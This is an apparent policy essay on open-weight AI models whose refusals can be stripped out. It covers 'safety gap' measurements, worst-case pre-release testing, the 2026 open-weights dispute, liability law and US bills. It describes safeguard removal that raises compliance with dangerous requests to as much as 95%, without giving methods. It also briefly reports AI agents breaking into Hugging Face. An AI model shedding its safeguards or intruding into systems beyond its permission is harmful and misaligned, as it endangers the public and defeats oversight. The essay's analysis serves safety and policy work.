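The harm that removing safeguards can do depends on the knowledge the model contains. Dombrowski and colleagues measured this for two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They multiplied a model's score on a test of weapons-related knowledge by the share of dangerous requests it complied with. They called the difference in this product with and without safeguards the "safety gap".

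The gap grew with size in both families. In the Llama models, scores on the biology test rose from about 55% for the smallest to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed these scores. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, and the altered ones with up to 95%. The table uses those two rates for both sizes to illustrate the calculation.

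| | Smallest Llama model | Largest Llama model |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the biology test | 55% | 85% |
| Score × 5% compliance | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Score × 95% compliance | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Gap | 0.49 | 0.77 |

If anything, this understates the growth, because the test is multiple choice with four options and random guessing would score 25%. The smallest model scored 30 points above that, and the largest scored 60 points above it.

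Testing only the original models would have shown almost none of this, because their results stayed low and roughly constant as model size increased. Dombrowski and colleagues concluded that testing a model with its safeguards intact gives a misleading estimate of how much it could help an attacker.

These figures don't show how likely an attack is to succeed. The knowledge test consists of harmless questions on related subjects, because publishing real weapons questions and answers would be dangerous. Novices using AI have also done far better on written biology questions than in the laboratory. Dombrowski and colleagues warned that two model families are too few to establish a general pattern. Still, they have good reason to expect the same pattern in other families, since larger models generally contain more knowledge and training them to refuse requests doesn't erase it.

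### Testing as if the refusals were gone

A developer should therefore judge an open-weight model before release as if somebody had already removed its refusals, because somebody probably will, perhaps within hours.

OpenAI did more than this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes versions of the larger model that were made to comply with dangerous requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and in attacking computers. Even these versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level of danger in both areas. They may have been slightly better at biology than other open-weight models, but they did not substantially advance what such models could do. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the weights.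 It had also filtered some dangerous material from the training data.

This was a much stronger test than counting how often a model refuses. It was also better than only comparing the model with competitors, because OpenAI had a fixed level that the model was not supposed to reach. But the company was judging its own product, although outside experts reviewed the method. The result can also go out of date, because people find better ways to train and use a model after its release. If a later test goes badly, the developer can't withdraw the model.

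Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, also bases the decision on what a model could enable. Meta said it would not release a model that would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack unless it first reduced the risk, and that it would stop developing a model that could enable an otherwise impossible attack of this kind. It also promised that its tests would account for tools an attacker might add to a model. For a model with public weights, a sensible reading of that promise includes testing with the refusals removed, since refusals can't count as a lasting reduction in risk.

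Not every developer follows this rule. If they all did, removal tools would matter less, because a tool would only turn a model into a version that its developer had already considered safe enough to publish. OpenAI's and Meta's tests were also about catastrophic risks, so a model could pass them and still write scam messages or stories about child abuse once its refusals were removed.

### The dispute over open weights in 2026

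In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Reports followed that some Trump administration officials wanted to restrict Chinese open-weight models.

On 24 July, 77 organisations signed a letter organised by Microsoft in defence of open weights (PPC Land, *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, 2026). By early August it had 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). They argued that relying only on closed models "is not inherently safe", because people can break into or misuse them, and they can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. The signatories had a recent example, since OpenAI's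 agents had broken into Hugging Face that month. Their argument is a good one against treating closed models as safe, but it doesn't answer the concern that nobody can correct an open model.

Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign. Some observers accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business, and on 27 July Amodei replied that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." He called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he argued that open models can be riskier than closed ones, because it is very difficult to add safeguards or monitor use and developers can't withdraw the weights, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests*. Anthropic wanted safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. It also wanted tighter controls on chips and action against industrial-scale distillation,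 the training of one model on another's outputs.

The Next Web pointed out that Anthropic had argued almost the opposite in June, when the government restricted Anthropic's models. The company called that order disproportionate because other models could do the same things. The letter's defenders could make the same argument about open-weight models, since restricting them mainly takes a capability away from people who obey the rules. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya doubted that the company's argument about China was about safety at all, because Anthropic sells its models to American defence customers.

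These criticisms of Anthropic's consistency and motives are fair, but they weaken its testing proposal less, because the tests would apply to its own models too. The proposal would still restrict open models more in practice. If a closed model is found to contain too much knowledge about weapons, its developer can add filters, limit access and still release it. The developer of an open-weight model would have to remove the knowledge or keep the weights private. That difference is justified if the danger is real, but it explains why companies that publish weights suspect the proposal is effectively a ban on open models.

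### Who should answer for an altered model

Somebody who uses an altered model to cause serious harm is responsible for it, but may be anonymous or unable to pay. Victims might then seek compensation from the person who altered the model, the programmer who wrote the tool for removing safeguards, the site that hosted the altered model or the company that trained the original.

Some people favour strict liability, which holds a company responsible for harm even if it was neither careless nor ill-intentioned. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, compared it to the rule in many places that a tiger's owner is responsible for any injuries it causes, whatever precautions the owner took. He warned that strict liability could curtail open-source AI development.

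Strict liability seems likely to discourage open release if it covers altered copies. A company with a closed model can improve its filters after an incident, but a developer that published its weights two years ago can't fix the copies others have downloaded and would remain liable for what strangers did with them. A large company might buy insurance or stop publishing its best models, while a university might have to stop publishing models altogether. Strict liability would have the advantage of pushing developers to test their models with refusals removed before release, but a duty to do that testing would have the same effect with less harm to open research.

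A duty of care is narrower, because a company can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable precautions. A US Senate discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act would require developers and deployers (those who put a model into use) to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). After Heretic's release, a developer could hardly claim that it didn't foresee people removing its model's refusals. A court would still have to decide which precautions were reasonable for a company that can't control downloaded copies of its model.

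U.S. Senator Dick Durbin's bill *S. 2937* (2025) has separate sections on the liability of developers and deployers. Altered models don't fit this division neatly. A hobbyist who removes a model's refusals and uploads the result has not developed it in the ordinary sense and may never deploy it. A company like Abliteration, which charges for access to altered models, is much easier to classify as a deployer and easier to sue.

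Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. Those duties cover only the modification. Removing refusals takes so little computing that people who do it would stay far below the threshold. The threshold sensibly spares small firms that adapt a model for their customers, but the amount of computing is a poor guide to how much more dangerous a change makes a model.

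Under the EU's AI Act, the original developer of a model powerful enough to pose "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk even if it publishes the weights. In effect, the EU puts most of the responsibility for a cheap alteration on the developer, which could have tested for it before release. The newer bans on systems that make sexual images without consent are an exception, since they can apply to whoever supplies the altered system.

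### The American bills

Congress had passed none of the following proposals by early December 2026, and most of them would work better for closed models than for open ones.

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). It would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers only companies that operate a model, offer it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earn at least $500 million a year from it. Lieu said the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, but he didn't rule out including them in an alert system later. Officials would have to update the definitions every year and consider how companies make their weights available. A service that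 sells altered models would almost certainly earn too little to be covered.

The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House on the same day, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), developers would have to publish a report on a model's capabilities and risks before or when they deploy it. The computing total includes any later "substantial modification", a term that officials would define within 180 days. If they decided that removing refusals was substantial, anyone who altered a very large model this way might have to publish a report too. But the bill covers those who have trained such a model, or started to, and it is doubtful whether an alteration that takes little computing counts as training.

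The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. In *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), the Canary Institute welcomed this as the first federal bill that would let someone turn a frontier model off. An order could make the developer of an open-weight model stop offering it, but would not affect copies other people already had. For such models, the power would be useful mainly before release, if officials learned of the danger in time. The Canary Institute noted that only about five companies would have to employ outside checkers with a duty to warn of danger.

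The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes a form of marginal risk, because it counts help with a weapon only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available". This is sensible for facts in a textbook, but it could unintentionally favour open models. If people can already get the same help from an altered model, the developer of the next open model could argue that its model adds no risk, which is the problem with using competitors as the baseline.

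Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that a draft under negotiation in the Senate would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court. This power would suit open weights better than the other measures because it is the only one that doesn't depend on controlling copies after release. It is also the most drastic, and the negotiators had not agreed how much power the government should have.

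Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

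The newest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. They published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December, according to a release from Beyer's office that Targeted News Service carried. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks and civil penalties for frontier developers, along with emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Once a model's weights were public, that authority would face the same limit as the authority in the FRONTIER Act.

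The two House bills differ on what states could add. Jacobs calls her proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could adopt stricter rules. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk. It would probably still allow a state law on distributing removal tools, because the programmers who write them do not usually develop frontier models.
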